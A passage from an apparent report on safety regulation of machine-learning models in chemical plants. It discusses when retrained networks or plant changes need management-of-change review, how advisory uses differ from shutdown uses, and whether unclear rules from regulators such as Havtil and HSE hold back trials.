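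The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. This is sensible for a pump but could create a loophole for a network. If the specification says only that the average error must be below 0.8 °C, almost every retrained version will satisfy it, including one that has become dangerous when the feed is cold. A plant should therefore treat any new set of weights as a change, even if the inputs, the screen and the test error look the same. A model that keeps learning in operation can't follow this procedure because its weights change before anyone reviews them.

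Operators also can't rely on the next full hazard study to review a retrained model. If a plant retrains every year and revalidates its study every five years, it will use four versions between studies that can only be reviewed through management of change.

How much work a new version takes depends on its use. For the advisory network, the evidence about the shutdown and its wiring remains valid, but engineers have to repeat the accuracy tests and attribution checks. They need new operator trials if the estimate is now wrong more often or in more convincing ways. For the shutdown network, they also have to rerun the proofs and test it on new simulated accidents. In both cases, they should keep the old version so the plant can go back to it.

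Changes to the plant can also invalidate the case, even if the model's weights stay the same. A fourth recipe, a moved thermometer or a new type of stirrer takes the reactor outside the operational design domain. Someone reviewing the new stirrer may not know that a network uses its power draw as an input, so the plant's change form should include a question about whether any learned model depends on the equipment. FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* reports Safe Work Australia's similarly broad advice that changing existing AI or other digital technology may introduce new risks or alter old ones.

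### Do unclear rules hold back safe trials?

Companies have repeatedly asked Havtil for guidance, and its auditors often meet decision makers who know little about how the rules cover AI. A company that can't tell what an inspector will accept has a reason to put off even a harmless trial. The EU also gave missing standards as one reason for postponing its duties for high-risk AI systems.

The complaint is fair when a model is used for shutdowns, because no recognised route exists for a model made for one reactor. It is weaker for models that give advice, since none of the laws described here prevents an operator from running a network on live readings with its output hidden from the control room, as long as its connection can't disturb the safety systems. HSE has also tried regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new technology with regulators involved, and has worked with the nuclear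 and environmental regulators on using sandboxes for AI in nuclear installations.

Clearer rules would make such trials easier to start, but they wouldn't supply the missing evidence for a shutdown. At one estimate a minute, the estimator would produce 525,600 estimates in a year of hidden operation, but the reactor would have only a 10% chance of losing its cooling in that time.
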